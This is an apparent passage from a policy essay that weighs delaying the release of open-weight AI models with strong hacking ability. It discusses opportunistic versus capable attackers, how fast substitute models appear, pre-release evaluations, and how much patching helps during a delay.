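The AI Frontiers commentary supports restricting general-purpose models only where strong evidence shows a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It argued in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Tests of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since made that claim outdated for hacking. The concern about dependence remains, since withholding a model that is dangerous in attackers' hands can still hurt everyone else.

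As a possible alternative to restriction, the commentary suggests requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with CAISI or AISI, and document their reasons for publishing. These steps also take time, as the institutes' tests of Kimi K3 did, so even this proposal could require a short delay.

### Attackers who have no substitute

Supporters of delay can reply that it is also meant to stop less capable people. An intelligence agency may steal a model or train its own, but a small-time fraudster can do neither. Commey calls people like the fraudster opportunistic attackers and expects their rate of finding substitutes to be close to zero while the weights are restricted. At Commey's starting rates, releasing the weights therefore raises an opportunistic attacker's chance of having the capability after a year by close to 100 percentage points, compared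 with 39 for a capable adversary.

This reply answers much of the argument that restriction favors adversaries. Even a delay that is useless against spies can prevent a great deal of crime. Its value then depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each could do with the model. No one has measured either, and Commey lists both among the missing facts needed for a release decision.

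A rate of zero seems too low when other companies keep publishing models. If those models keep lagging in hacking ability by as much as they have recently, even a long delay would hold opportunists back for only about 4 to 7 months. Some may not have to wait that long, because they can try to trick a hosted model into helping. Others would have to wait longer because they lack the hardware to run a large model.

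Patching should also help most against opportunists. Someone with little skill will usually look for a machine with a known flaw, while a well-funded agency can spend months searching for a new one. If defenders use the delay to fix the flaws that a newly published model finds easily, many opportunists will have to work harder or go elsewhere. People who never install the patches will remain exposed. Qualys estimated that 9 percent of its cases, about 47 million, had no prospect of repair in the near term. A longer delay would do little for the owners of those systems unless someone also helped them replace or protect what they could not patch.
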